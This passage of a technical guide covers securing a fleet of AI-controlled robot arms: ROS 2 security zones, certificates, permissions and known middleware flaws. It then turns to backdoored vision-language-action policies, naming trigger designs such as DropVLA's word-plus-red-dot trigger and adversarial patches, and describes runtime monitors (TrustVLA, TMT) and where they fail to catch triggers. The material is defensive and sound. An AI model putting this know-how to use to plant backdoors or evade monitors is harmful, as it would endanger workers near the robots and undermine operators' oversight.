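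The second and third steps follow IEC 62443, a series of international standards for securing industrial control systems. The series groups equipment with the same security needs into zones, and groups the communication links between zones into conduits. Its part on risk assessment, IEC 62443-3-2, calls for separating control equipment from business systems, and safety equipment from other equipment. It also recommends separate zones for wireless devices and for devices that connect only temporarily, such as a technician's laptop. The operator gives each zone and conduit a target security level, from 1 (protection against casual or accidental misuse) to 4 (protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources).

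Suppose each of the fleet's 200 arms has five components: a camera driver, the policy, a motion controller, a safety monitor and an update agent. On an undivided network, each component could reach the other 999. If each arm had its own zones, a component could reach at most the other four on its arm and a gateway to the site's servers.

The gateway should pass only the messages on a fixed list. *ROS2 Connect* (2026) describes such a gateway for operating robots remotely. Its server processes only authentication messages until a client presents a valid token, and then forwards only the topics, services and actions that the integrator has listed. The fleet's gateway might need just two topics per arm, one for instructions and one for status reports. Someone with a stolen token could still give an arm the wrong job, but could not send it motion commands.

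### Certificates and enclaves

Network boundaries don't stop an intruder who is already inside a zone, so the programs there need identities too. ROS 2 uses DDS Security, an extension of the DDS standard that defines five kinds of plug-in. In *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration*, Fazzari (2019) explains that ROS 2 uses three of them, for authentication, access control and cryptography. ROS 2 leaves out logging, which the standard makes optional, so the operator needs another way to record who tried to join.

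Each participant has a private key and a certificate that ties the matching public key to a name. A certificate authority that all participants trust signs the certificates. When two participants first connect, they exchange three messages in which each proves that it holds the private key for its certificate. They also calculate a shared secret that an eavesdropper cannot work out, and use it to exchange the keys that protect later messages.

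*DDS Security in ROS2* (2018), a presentation by the DDS supplier RTI, shows that each participant also checks the other's permissions and ignores any participant or topic connection that fails. So if an attacker rewrote a compromised component to skip its own checks, other participants would still check its permissions.

The SROS2 tools configure all this in ROS 2. They assign identities to enclaves, which Canonical's *ROS 2 Humble security* defines as a process or group of processes with the same identity and access rules. An enclave can cover a whole robot or even a swarm. Each component should have its own enclave and run in its own process. A single enclave for the whole arm is easier to set up, but it would let the camera driver send motion commands. Some integrators put the camera and policy nodes in one process to avoid copying images, but the nodes then share permissions.

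An enclave needs six files: its private key, its certificate, its permissions, the rules for the whole system, and the certificates of the authorities that sign identities and permissions. One authority usually signs both. ROS 2's *Understanding the security keystore* warns that anyone with the authority's private key can change the rules and add participants. A robot doesn't need this key to run, so the integrator should keep it offline.

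The computer that generates the keys also needs protection. The 2026 survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* cites a demonstration in which altered SROS2 tools stole credentials while generating them. The integrator should verify the origin of its tools and generate keys on an offline computer.

With five components on each of its 200 arms, the fleet needs 1,000 enclaves. If all the arms trusted the same authority and used the same topic names, a key stolen from arm 12 would also work on arm 137. A separate authority for each arm would prevent this, but the integrator would have 200 authority keys to protect. A simpler solution is to use one authority and give each arm its own topic names, so that arm 12's policy may publish only to arm 12's command topic.

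### Governance and permissions files

A signed governance file sets the rules for a whole DDS domain, the group of participants that can discover each other, and a signed permissions file sets the rules for one enclave.

| Governance setting | What it determines |
|---|---|
| Unauthenticated participants | Whether a program without a valid certificate may join |
| Join control | Whether a participant needs permission to enter the domain |
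| Discovery protection | Whether outsiders can read or forge the lists of topics |
| Read and write control, by topic | Whether the permissions files apply to that topic |
| Data protection, by topic | Whether DDS signs or encrypts the message's contents |
| Whole-packet protection | Whether DDS signs or encrypts the entire packet, including information about the sender |

The encryption in DDS Security hides messages and lets receivers detect changes to them. Signing leaves messages readable but prevents outsiders from forging them, which matters more than secrecy for motion commands.

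A signature in DDS Security is weaker than the digital signatures on firmware. It is a code computed with a key that the publisher shares with its subscribers, so any subscriber could forge that publisher's messages. The standard's stricter setting, origin authentication, adds a separate code for each subscriber, computed with a key that only that subscriber and the publisher have. The integrator should use it for every topic with more than one subscriber.

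A permissions file names the enclave, lists the topics it may publish and subscribe to, and gives start and end dates for those permissions. It should deny everything else. The file is signed, and with enforcement on, adding even a blank line invalidates the signature and prevents the node from starting.

*SROS2* (2022) introduces the tools, including one that discovers the required permissions from a running system. Its output is a good first draft, but it records only what happens while the tool is running. An arm does 12 or 13 tasks an hour, so an hour of recording would probably miss a recovery routine that runs once in 1,000 tasks. The arm would then fail when it first needed the routine. The draft could also allow connections that nobody needs. An engineer should compare it with the map and question every line.

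### Permissions for one arm

In this table, a dash means that the component may neither publish nor subscribe to the topic. The site gateway publishes the instructions.

| Topic | Camera driver | Policy | Motion controller | Safety monitor | Update agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Publish | Subscribe | – | – | – |
| Joint readings | – | Subscribe | Publish | Subscribe | – |
| Instructions | – | Subscribe | – | – | – |
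| Motion commands | – | Publish | Subscribe | Subscribe | – |
| Stop requests | – | Subscribe | Subscribe | Publish | – |
| Requests to park | – | – | Subscribe | – | Publish |
| Parking status | – | – | Publish | – | Subscribe |

The update agent can send a request to park the arm before a restart, but only the motion controller determines how the arm moves into its parked position. The safety monitor in the table is an ordinary program, and the arm's independent safety functions should work even if all seven topics fail.

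The next table shows what an attacker could do after taking over one component, assuming that origin authentication is on and the attacker cannot obtain the other components' keys.

| Compromised component | What it can still send | What the permissions block |
|---|---|---|
| Camera driver | False images, which may mislead the policy | Motion commands |
| Policy | Any motion command | False joint readings, stop requests and images |
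| Motion controller | False joint readings, and signals straight to the motors | False images and instructions |
| Safety monitor | Needless stop requests, or none when one is due | Motion commands |
| Update agent | Needless requests to park | Motion commands |

The policy's row matters most because the policy's job is to send motion commands. If a backdoor makes the policy swing the arm at a worker, the motion controller accepts the command because it comes from the right enclave with a valid certificate. Permissions limit who may send a command, but they don't check whether the movement is safe. With origin authentication, they do keep a compromised policy from hiding its actions by sending false joint readings to the safety monitor. Without it, the policy could forge those readings because it and the monitor both subscribe to them.

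The second assumption, that the attacker cannot obtain the other keys, is often false. DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar (2019), in *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy*, note that DDS Security assumes the operating system is secure and does not keep checking that it is. They exploited this by running a program that spied on the encryption software and by changing a security settings file. If all five components run on one computer, an attacker with full control of it can read every private key and send any message in the table. The update agent is especially dangerous because it usually needs high privileges to install software. Running each component under a separate user account helps, and moving the motion controller to its own computer helps more.

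### Making security compulsory and testing it

The security features are off by default. Even after an integrator turns them on, a participant with missing or invalid security files still starts, but without security. Secured participants won't communicate with an unsecured one, so a single faulty enclave would be noticeable because its component couldn't communicate with the others. But if an update deleted the files for the whole arm, all five components would start unsecured and communicate normally, so nobody would notice that the arm had lost its protection.

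Setting the security strategy to "Enforce" prevents this by making such participants fail to start. Fazzari specifies that the word is case-sensitive and that any other value selects the permissive mode, so typing "enforce" would leave the system permissive. The start-up script that contains this setting belongs in the verified system image, because otherwise an attacker who could edit the script could turn security off.

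A tester can check that the settings work by attacking them on a test arm with its motors disconnected. The tester tries to publish a motion command from a node with no certificate, a node with a certificate from another authority, a node with an expired certificate, and the camera driver's enclave. All four attempts should fail. The tester also sends a command from the policy's enclave, which should succeed, to rule out the possibility that a fault such as a broken network cable blocked the others.

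The permission table covers five components, each of which could publish or subscribe to any of seven topics, making 70 combinations. The table permits 16, and the middleware should refuse the other 54. A script can try all 70 in a few minutes, so the integrator can repeat the test after every update.

### Flaws in secure ROS 2

Deng and colleagues looked for flaws in SROS2 itself. They built a formal model of how ROS 2 nodes communicate and used software to search it for states that break the security rules. They assumed an attacker who fully controls one robot in a group whose owner has configured everything correctly. They found four flaws in the three ROS 2 versions they examined.

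| Flaw | Effect | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Old permissions files remain valid | A robot keeps using permissions that the owner has withdrawn | Instructions for revoking certificates by hand, but no automatic fix at publication |
| New permissions load only at a restart | A robot that refuses to restart its nodes keeps its old permissions | No complete fix; the owner can make all participants leave and rejoin |
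| DDS signs whole packets but does not encrypt them by default | An eavesdropper learns which nodes use which topics | The integrator can change the setting |
| Official example projects put too much in permissions files | A robot can read other nodes' access rights in its own file | Separate, minimal files |

The first flaw resembles the old-update attack on firmware. In a simulated airport, a cleaning robot kept its access to areas where it no longer worked and closed automatic doors on the other robots. In a trial with three small wheeled robots, the attacker exploited the first two flaws to send false positions for another robot. The coordinating computer then planned a bad route, and that robot crashed into walls and other robots. When obstacle avoidance was on, the robot stopped working instead.

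Deng and colleagues argue that the first two flaws cannot be fully patched, because an owner with an unreliable network can't constantly watch what every robot is running. The Humble release of ROS 2 supports certificate revocation lists, which let an authority cancel certificates before they expire. A new list helps only if every honest participant receives it. The replacement certificate also needs a new name, because permissions files are tied to names and the old file would otherwise match the new certificate.

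These two flaws should matter less for the fleet than for the robots in the experiments, whose permissions changed with every task. An arm that has never had permission to command its neighbour has no old permissions file to reuse for that purpose. The integrator should therefore avoid granting broad permissions even for a day, such as while installing an arm.

The third flaw was known earlier. Mayoral Vilches (2019), in *Set rtps_protection_kind to ENCRYPT by default*, proposed encrypting whole packets. A maintainer replied that this might add significant overhead by encrypting each message twice, and that his own attempt didn't seem to have stopped the leak. The proposal was still open in June 2022. An integrator that changes the setting should capture some traffic to check whether node and topic names are still visible.

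Deng and colleagues also offer a different defence, in which the publisher encrypts each message with a one-time key and encrypts that key separately for every permitted recipient. Recipients check the sender against a list from the owner, so a robot can no longer gain access by presenting an old file of its own. When they repeated the physical attacks, Deng and colleagues could no longer exploit the first three flaws. The method doesn't prevent an insider from flooding the network with messages.

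In the later paper *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems*, Xia, Gao and Shi devised ways to gain privileges or extract information when several users share one ROS 2 system. *Cybersecurity in the ROS 2 communication middleware*, an account of research on six DDS products, reports serious flaws in Fast DDS, the ROS 2 default, and shows that products respond differently to the same discovery message. The integrator should therefore follow the security notices for the exact product and version it uses. But some notices are unreliable. Freexian's entry *CVE-2024-29442*, on alleged unauthorised access in ROS 2 Humble, records that several outside parties dispute the flaw and calls the report "bogus".

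### What protection costs and how often it is on

Encryption takes processor time, mostly for images. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels is about 0.92 megabytes, so a stream of 30 images per second carries 27.6 megabytes per second. At an assumed encryption speed of 1 gigabyte per second, each image takes 0.9 milliseconds, and the stream occupies about 3 percent of one processor core on the sender and a similar share on the receiver. Encrypting each image twice would double this load. A motion command with seven numbers is so small that the fixed work of handling the message takes longer than encrypting it.

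Occasional long delays matter more than the average delay. At 25 commands a second, a command is due every 40 milliseconds, so an extra millisecond does no harm. In a joint control loop that runs 1,000 times a second, the same delay would use up the whole interval, which is a good reason to keep that loop inside the motion controller and off the bus.

Published tests are a poor guide to such delays. *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (2018) used virtual machines on two Windows computers, which behave differently from a robot's processor. *Distributed Robotic Systems in the Edge-Cloud Continuum with ROS 2* (2022), a review, describes tests over wired, wireless and private virtual networks. It suggests these tests could help engineers choose security settings. But *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (2026), a survey, argues that benchmarks without realistic competing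 traffic cannot reproduce the irregular timing that encryption causes under load.

The integrator should measure message delays on its own arm at full production load, with security on and off, and look at the slowest messages. An arm sends 90,000 commands an hour, so if one in 1,000 arrives too late, 90 are late every hour even though the average delay looks excellent.

The effort of setting up ROS 2 security may discourage users more than the processor time it takes. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* reports that teams often do without security because of the work of configuring it and managing certificates, and that numerous systems are only partly configured although their developers believe they are using ROS 2 security. "Numerous" doesn't show how common unprotected robots are. A supplier's statement that its robot "supports" ROS 2 security doesn't show that the security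 is on, so an operator should ask for the results of a test with an unauthorised node.

### Zenoh as an alternative to DDS

ROS 2 can also run over Zenoh, a newer protocol that carries messages between programs. According to ROS 2's *About Different Middleware Vendors*, the standard packages have included Zenoh as an option since the Kilted Kaiju release. In the next release, Lyrical Luth, Zenoh has the highest level of support on all platforms, although Fast DDS remains the default.

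A robot that switches to Zenoh still needs certificates and permissions. According to Zenoh's *Security*, the protocol adds no encryption or signatures and relies on the connection beneath it to provide them, for example through TLS, the encryption that secure websites use. Software above the protocol enforces access control. A ROS 2 tool can generate Zenoh's security settings from SROS2 policies and keys, so the permission table for the arm would carry over.

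The main difference is where the protection applies. *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* describes Zenoh's approach as security at chosen boundaries, so that only traffic crossing them incurs the overhead of encryption. This suits an arm whose components share one trusted computer and communicate with the site through a single link. But an intruder inside the boundary would find the traffic there unprotected. TLS also protects each connection separately, so a Zenoh router decrypts each message it forwards and encrypts it again. An attacker who took over the router could read and change all of these messages, so the integrator should protect the router as carefully as the motion controller.

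### Attacks that bypass the middleware

Some attacks reach a robot without using ROS 2. In May 2026, the robot arm maker Universal Robots disclosed a flaw in the Dashboard Server, a network service for controlling an arm remotely. Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) states that an attacker who can reach the service can run commands on the arm's operating system without logging in. The flaw affects PolyScope 5 software versions before 5.25.1 and has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The company knew of no public exploitation when it published the notice.

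An attacker can use the flaw only if the owner has enabled the service and the attacker can reach its port. On an undivided site network, one infected office computer could attack every unpatched arm. If a firewall lets only one maintenance computer reach the port, the attacker must take over that computer first. Universal Robots recommends installing the update and, until then, isolating the arm from business networks, turning off the service if nobody uses it, and restricting access to trusted computers. ROS 2 permissions would not help, because the Dashboard Server is not a ROS 2 node.

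Firewalls don't stop an attacker who connects over Bluetooth. UniPwn, the 2025 attack that VicOne recounts, gave an attacker within Bluetooth range full control of a Unitree robot's computer. UniBLEed followed in August 2026. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that the researcher Olivier Laflamme found two ways to take full control of the computer that handles the humanoid's locomotion. One starts from a nearby network, where segmentation can block it, and the other starts over Bluetooth.

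The Bluetooth attack also relied on Unitree's cloud service, which gave any account holder key material for other people's robots. Unitree fixed this in July 2026, so an attacker now needs an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. The demonstration Laflamme used to test the attack's spread between two robots in one room therefore no longer works. When the article appeared on 28 August, nobody had verified which firmware version, if any, fixes the two flaws on the robot itself.

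An attacker with full control of a robot's computer can use any DDS keys stored there, so the robot's certificates would still pass other robots' checks. Zones limit which machines the compromised robot can reach through the network, but they cannot stop it from attacking a nearby robot over Bluetooth. The fleet's operator should check whether its robot arms contain Bluetooth radios and disable or remove any that aren't needed.

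## Detecting and containing a compromised controller in operation

A robot arm can still do something harmful after reviewers have watched every demonstration, the arm has verified its firmware and checkpoint, and the motion controller has been restricted to commands from the policy's enclave. The approved checkpoint may contain a backdoor whose trigger has never appeared, or someone may fool a sound policy through its camera or its instructions. Triggering the backdoor or fooling the policy doesn't change a file or a certificate, so the operator also has to watch the policy while it runs and limit the damage it can do.

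### Attacks through the camera and the instruction

An adversarial patch is a pattern computed to make a model fail when it appears in the camera image. *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch that a policy mistakes for the robot's own arm, so the policy plans its movements from the wrong starting point. In tests on 12 policies in the LIBERO simulation, a patch covering 5 percent of the image raised the average failure rate from about 13 percent to 63.68 percent. The team computed the patch on a model outside those 12, so an attacker may not need a copy of the fleet's policy.

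Failure rates varied widely around this average. The four policies based on OpenVLA failed almost every time, while four based on another design, CronusVLA, failed in 11 to 26 percent of rollouts. The experimenters inserted the patch directly into simulated images. They did not test whether a printed patch on a workbench would work under changing light and from changing angles.

Attackers can also manipulate a controller through its instructions. The DropVLA backdoor opens the gripper only when the instruction contains the word "carefully" and the image contains a red dot. A word can also disrupt a policy that has no backdoor, as the trigger word in *!Imperio, smolVLA* did.

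The operator can easily close most of the instruction channel to attackers. The fleet has only 13 tasks, so the site's gateway can send a task number, and each arm can look up the approved sentence for it. Nobody could then add a word to an instruction. This doesn't help if an approved sentence already contains the trigger, or if the robot must accept free-text orders.

The camera is harder to restrict because it has to show whatever is on the bench. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* quotes Juraj Janosik, an executive at the security firm ESET, who argues that no single sensor should determine a physical action. He wants robots to compare camera data with data from other sensors and move to a safer state when they conflict. In the fleet, the joint sensors measure the arm's position even if a patch misleads the camera, and a depth camera would register a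 printed arm as a flat sheet. But this comparison will not detect a trigger that is a real mug, because the sensor data will be correct and will not conflict.

### How TrustVLA works

TrustVLA is a monitor that looks for signs of a backdoor inside the running policy and then tries to remove the trigger from the image. Fu, Guo and colleagues, a separate team from the one behind the patch, designed it for a user who can read the model's internal numbers but does not want to retrain it. It works in five steps:

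1. Before deployment, the integrator runs the policy on ordinary scenes and records the normal range of a warning score. The alarm threshold lies just above that range.
2. In operation, the monitor computes the score each time the policy chooses actions.
3. If the score exceeds the threshold, the monitor searches the image for a small region that may be responsible.
4. It hides each candidate region in turn and computes the score again. It accepts a region only if hiding it brings the score back below the threshold.
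5. It fills the accepted region with a plausible background, and the policy acts on the repaired image. If no region passes the test, the monitor reports a failure, and the robot should stop.

The score depends on how certain the model appears to be about each part of its input. The model represents the image as a grid of 256 squares and processes them through many layers. At each layer, TrustVLA converts the numbers for a square into scores for every token in the model's vocabulary, and turns those scores into a total amount of evidence E. The uncertainty is

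uncertainty = V / (E + 2V)

where V is the size of the vocabulary. With no evidence the uncertainty is one half, and it approaches zero as the evidence grows. In an ordinary scene, some squares are much more uncertain than others. In the backdoored models that the team examined, the trigger made the uncertainty nearly uniform across the image in the later layers. The warning score adds up three kinds of deviation from ordinary rollouts: unusually low uncertainty, unusually strong evidence, and unusually uneven uncertainty in the first layer.

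The search in step 3 uses attention, the weight that the model gives to each square. It picks squares that get more attention in the later layers than on average over all layers. Attention alone is a poor guide because a clean model also attends strongly to the object it is about to grasp, so step 4 tests each region by hiding it. The hidden region may cover at most 16 squares, about 6 percent of the image.

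In simulation, TrustVLA cut the average success rates of the BadVLA and INFUSE attacks from 100 percent to 7.0 and 2.2 percent, respectively. Compressing the images or adding noise to them left both rates at 100 percent. TrustVLA detected the trigger in 1,989 of 2,000 BadVLA rollouts, so most of the remaining failures came from the repair. When the experimenters told TrustVLA where the trigger was, average task success rose from 90.2 to 96.1 percent. The search for the trigger did worst in cluttered scenes with several objects to handle, conditions found on many workbenches.

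In tests on the team's real robot arm, the trigger was a purple block. With the block in view, TrustVLA raised the poisoned policy's successes from 2 to 39 out of 60, close to the 45 the policy achieved without the block.

Monitoring an ordinary scene took 6 to 21 milliseconds each time the policy chose actions, compared with more than 100 for the policy itself. The search is slower, at roughly 0.4 seconds, or ten control steps at 25 steps a second. This estimate comes from triggered rollouts, in which TrustVLA ran the search in only 3 to 8 percent of queries but the average time rose by 10 to 32 milliseconds. The arm should not keep following old commands during a search.

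### Where TrustVLA fails

TrustVLA can repair an image only if the trigger is visible, compact and separable from the objects the robot needs. It cannot erase a trigger that tints the whole image, and if the trigger is the workpiece itself, hiding it would hide an object the robot needs. Repairing the image also cannot remove a trigger word in the instruction. The team expects the monitor to raise an alarm and stop the robot when it encounters such triggers, but did not test them.

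TrustVLA did less well in another group's tests. *TMT*, which presents a competing monitor, applied TrustVLA to tasks that were not in its calibration data. TrustVLA again caught every BadVLA rollout, but it caught only 18 percent of GoBA rollouts and 0.4 percent of DropVLA rollouts. In the GoBA test, it also raised an alarm in 50.86 percent of the rollouts without a trigger, a higher rate than in the rollouts with one. GoBA uses an ordinary object as its trigger, a kind of attack that TrustVLA is meant to handle.

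The competing team did the adapting and had an interest in the outcome, but the gap has a plausible explanation. BadVLA and INFUSE make the policy fail, which disturbs its internal values in an obvious way, whereas GoBA makes it perform a different task competently, which may disturb them less.

An attacker who knows about TrustVLA could also train a backdoor to keep the warning score normal. Fu, Guo and colleagues, who designed the monitor, tried this twice and still detected all 50 triggered rollouts each time. Two attempts by the designers are weak evidence of how the monitor would perform against a determined attacker.

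### How TMT works

*TMT* learns what the policy's internal values look like in ordinary rollouts and raises an alarm when they become hard to predict. It has two parts, and either can raise the alarm on its own.

The first part examines the numbers X that enter the main body of the model, which represent the image and the instruction. During training, the engineer mixes X with random noise ε in varying proportions, and a small network f learns to predict ε − X from the mixture. In operation there is no noise, and since the noise averages zero, the best prediction is −X. The warning score is the average squared error of that prediction:

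score = ‖X + f(X)‖² / (number of values in X)

The network was trained only on ordinary inputs, so it should predict those well and unfamiliar ones badly. It also receives a summary of the previous input, because what is normal depends on what the arm was doing a moment ago.

The second part examines how the numbers change from one layer of the model to the next. Another network learns to predict each change, and the warning score comes from the image squares and words whose changes it predicts worst. TMT monitors only one pair of neighbouring layers, which it can choose only after the first part flags a suspicious rollout on a task from the training data. If the changes between layers in that rollout are also abnormal, TMT selects the pair with the largest deviation and uses it from then on.

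The experimenters trained TMT on three tasks and tested it on others, using policies with three different backdoors.

| Backdoor | Triggered rollouts detected | False alarms in benign rollouts | Triggered rollouts detected by the first part alone | Average delay, in policy queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.57% | 100% | 0 |
| GoBA | 83.43% | 8.57% | 0.57% | 0.28 |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 15.2% | 5.68 |

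These are the best results so far for unfamiliar tasks, but the fourth column shows how much they depend on the earlier incident. Until TMT has caught the GoBA backdoor once on a familiar task, it can use only its first part, which misses almost every GoBA rollout on unfamiliar tasks. The published detection rates therefore apply only after a first encounter with the backdoor, and that encounter could injure someone.

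The fleet's integrator can avoid much of this problem because the arms do the same 13 tasks every day. When the experimenters trained TMT on every task, the first part alone detected 95.4 to 100 percent of triggered rollouts. The two parts together raised false alarms on 0.6 to 1.6 percent of benign rollouts. The integrator should therefore collect ordinary rollouts of all 13 tasks, and repeat this whenever it adds a task or retrains the policy.

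The delay also matters because each policy query produces a chunk of movements. If each chunk lasts one second, a delay of 5.68 queries is almost six seconds, and an arm with the DropVLA backdoor would have opened its gripper well before then.

*TMT* calls the comparison post hoc, meaning the team did not fix the analysis before seeing the data. The settings may therefore suit these three backdoors better than they would suit a new one. In one demonstration of a backdoor attack, the robot had to put a carrot in a pot but picked up a knife when an aubergine was in view. In a small test on a real arm, TMT caught every triggered rollout and raised no false alarms on two unfamiliar tasks. A much simpler anomaly detector from 2018 did equally well, so the test does not show that TMT's extra complexity was necessary.

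Neither monitor's tests included an adversarial patch on a policy without a backdoor. Both might react to one, because a patch also disturbs the model's internal numbers, but the integrator would have to test this.

### Cleaning the image

Zhang and colleagues, who planted backdoors in policies for two industrial arms, also tried to block the trigger while the arms were working. Their software uses clean demonstrations to separate the objects that matter for the task from the rest of the workspace. It then checks whether the policy's attention falls on anything outside the task area and, if so, cleans those pixels before the policy receives the image.

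With the trigger in view and the defence on, the attack worked in 1 of 5 rollouts. In the same table, the arm completed its task in all 5, and the paper does not explain how both can be true. The arm may have dropped a screw and picked it up again. One successful attack in five rollouts is compatible with a true success rate of about 1 to 72 percent.

The loss of throughput was small. In ten minutes, a system with a desktop graphics card completed 31 task cycles without the defence and 32 with it. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer small enough to mount on a robot, the count fell from 32 to 29. A real 9 percent drop would mean about 5,600 fewer tasks a day across the fleet, but this difference could be due to chance because it comes from a single ten-minute run.

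This method assumes the trigger lies outside the task area, but an attacker could put it on the workpiece or the arm, where the software does not alter the pixels. Zhang and colleagues reply that such a trigger would often disappear from view as the arm moves, making the attack less reliable. That seems right for a sticker on the gripper, but less so for a mark on the top of every box the arm lifts.

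Bera, a second image cleaner, described by Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) in *When Attention Betrays*, has more evidence from real robots. It compares each part of the image with statistics from successful clean episodes and selects the parts that are both unusual and heavily attended to. A separate network then redraws them from their surroundings. Across two models and four tasks, with 30 trials of each, Bera cut the attack success rate from 90–97 percent to 3–13 percent. It lowered the success rate in ordinary trials by at most 3.33 percentage points.

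Blocking the attack did not always allow the robot to complete its task. On one of the two models, the robot performed the correct action in an average of 74 percent of the triggered trials. The main trigger, a checkerboard that covered a tenth of the view, was also easy to find. A red bottle cap, which looked natural in the scene, was harder to remove.

Image cleaning also carries a risk, because the software may erase something real. A hand reaching into the workspace is, like a trigger, an unexpected object outside the task area. If the software painted over the hand, the policy would move as if nobody were there. Any function that protects people must therefore use the original image or, better, a different sensor.

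### False alarms across the fleet

A false-alarm rate that looks low in a paper can produce too many alarms to review in a fleet that runs 60,000 rollouts a day. The last column is based on a person spending two minutes on each alarm.

| Test | False alarms in the test | Alarms a day in the fleet | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMT, BadVLA policy | 0.57% | About 340 | 11 hours |
| TMT, GoBA policy | 8.57% | About 5,100 | 171 hours |
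| TMT, DropVLA policy | None in 250 rollouts | Up to about 720 | Up to 24 hours |
| TrustVLA, its designers' tests | None in 2,000 rollouts | Up to about 90 | Up to 3 hours |

The last two rows use the 95 percent upper bound for a test of n trials without failures, about 3/n. The 250 is inferred from the published percentages. The 0.57 percent is also uncertain, because it fits 2 alarms in 350 rollouts, which is compatible with 40 to 1,200 alarms a day.

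Almost all of these alarms would be false. If a trigger turned up in one task in 100,000, or about 0.6 times a day, then with the GoBA figures the monitor would catch one real attack every two days and raise more than 10,000 false alarms in that time. Staff who have dismissed thousands of alarms in a row will probably dismiss the real one.

Requiring both parts of TMT to agree before raising an alarm would have missed nearly every attack in the GoBA test, because the first part caught only 0.57 percent of the triggered rollouts. The rule would have removed all the false alarms, since those from the two parts never overlapped.

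Training the monitor on all 13 tasks is a better way to cut false alarms. The integrator should then run it for a week or two without letting it stop anything, and count the alarms by task, arm and time of day. A cluster of alarms at one workstation may have a fixable cause, such as a reflection or a new brand of packaging.

### What the robot should do on an alarm

If an arm waited ten minutes for a person after every alarm, 5,100 alarms would use up about 860 of the fleet's 4,800 arm-hours a day, or 18 percent. A 30-second automatic check would use less than 1 percent. The response should therefore begin with a quick automatic check and become more drastic as the evidence of compromise grows.

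| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| One alarm | Discard the remaining movements in the chunk, hold the part, take new images and query the policy again |
| The alarm persists | Put the part in a reserve tray with a fixed, preprogrammed motion, save the recording and skip the task |
| Alarms on several arms with the same object in view, or an alarm together with a wrong action | Stop the arms that share the policy and begin the incident procedure |
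| A speed, force or workspace limit exceeded | Stop at once, and wait for a person to restart the arm |

The response must not depend on the policy, so the monitor sends its request to the motion controller, which carries out the preprogrammed motion without input from the policy. Cutting the power is rarely the best first step, since a gripper that needs power to hold its load would drop it. Stopping the arm in place can also be wrong, for example if it is pressing someone against a table, so people nearby need a way to push the arm back or release it.

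Alternatively, TrustVLA lets the arm carry on with the repaired image. That makes sense for putting a part down safely, but less sense for finishing the shift, because a confirmed trigger means that all 200 arms are running a backdoored policy, and the monitor may be unable to repair the image when the next trigger appears.

An attacker who learns that a certain sticker sets off the monitor could also halt production by leaving copies of it around the site. The staged response limits the harm from a single sticker, but the operator should treat a sudden wave of alarms as a possible attack in itself.

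### Limits that hold whatever the model does

Safety engineers propose a simpler approach, which is to put limits on speed, force and workspace in a separate controller that takes no input from the policy. Janosik makes this case in Computer Weekly, arguing that emergency stops, collision avoidance and operating limits should follow fixed rules, with the AI optimising only within them. His employer sells security software, but the principle comes from aviation, industrial control and medical devices, where designers have long relied on several independent safeguards.

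The main advantage of such a controller is that it doesn't have to detect an attack. If the arm may not exceed 0.25 metres per second near people, the controller stops it when it crosses that limit, whether the cause is a backdoor, a patch, a forged message or a bug. If the controller takes 0.2 seconds to react and brake, the arm travels at most about 5 centimetres after crossing the limit, compared with 20 centimetres at 1 metre per second. An engineer can test this by commanding the arm to go too fast and measuring what happens. The result remains valid after the integrator retrains the policy, unlike the result of any test of the policy itself.

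A control filter can enforce some limits more smoothly than an abrupt stop. One common kind uses a control barrier function, a number h that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The filter permits a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a constant that the engineer chooses. Let h be the distance from the gripper to the edge of its workspace, and let α be 2 per second. At 50 centimetres from the edge, the gripper may approach it at up to 1 metre per second. At 5 centimetres it may approach at only 10 centimetres per second, so it slows down as it nears the edge and never crosses it. If the policy asks for more, the filter substitutes the closest permitted command. The guarantee is only as good as the filter's model of the arm and its measurements. A filter that runs on the same computer as the policy is also exposed to anyone who takes over that computer, so the separate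 controller is still necessary.

Limits on force and workspace would have contained some of the published attacks. In the Bera experiments, the backdoor made robots strike a teddy bear or hit the table, which these limits are designed to prevent.

The same limits would not have stopped the industrial arms from dropping parts, because a drop exceeds none of them. Zhang and colleagues give other examples, including inserting a battery the wrong way round and putting an object in the wrong container. Each is a correct movement at the wrong time or place. Such a movement can still injure someone if the part is heavy, sharp or hot, so the operator's risk assessment has to cover what the arm carries as well as how it moves.

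Rules about the task could catch some of these errors. A controller outside the model could keep the gripper closed unless it is just above a tray or the table, which would block both the DropVLA attack and the dropped screws. A scale or barcode reader at each bin could catch a part in the wrong place. Someone has to write and maintain such rules for each task, which is feasible for 13 fixed tasks but not for a household robot that takes any request. Even in the fleet, the rules will cover only the mistakes someone anticipated.

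### Responding to an incident

Suppose arm 137 drops a part from half a metre while a roll of blue tape lies on the bench. The monitor raised an alarm two seconds before the drop, and a second arm did the same thing yesterday. The operator and integrator should already have agreed on how to respond.

1. **Stop safely.** The arm stops with its brakes on, and people stay out of its reach. If it is safe, the computer stays on, because a restart would erase any changes to the weights in memory.
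2. **Preserve the evidence.** Staff photograph the bench and leave the objects where they are, since one of them may be the trigger. They copy the camera images, instructions, joint readings, commands and monitor scores, together with the checkpoint, its digest and a fresh attestation report.
3. **Find the other robots at risk.** The operator searches its records for every arm that runs the same checkpoint. The integrator looks for other policies that share the base model, an adapter or the contractor's demonstrations.
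4. **Contain the problem.** If the action could injure someone, all 200 arms stop, at a cost of about 2,500 tasks an hour. If it only damages parts, the operator might clear the tape from every bench and continue at low speed, accepting that the backdoor may have a second trigger.
5. **Revert.** The arms return to an earlier approved version through the normal update process, provided that version doesn't share the suspected cause.
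6. **Revoke keys.** The integrator checks its transparency log for signatures it did not make, and replaces any key that the attacker may have used or copied. It must get the new keys to the arms before it cancels the old ones, or the arms may reject the repair.
7. **Trace the cause.** The integrator works out whether the fault came from the data, the build, the delivery or the scene.

The second step fails if the recordings no longer exist. RoboLineage averaged 72.6 mebibytes per rollout, and at that rate the fleet would produce about 4.2 tebibytes a day. The operator could keep all recordings for a few days and recordings of alarms for much longer, since 340 alarms would add only about 24 gibibytes a day.

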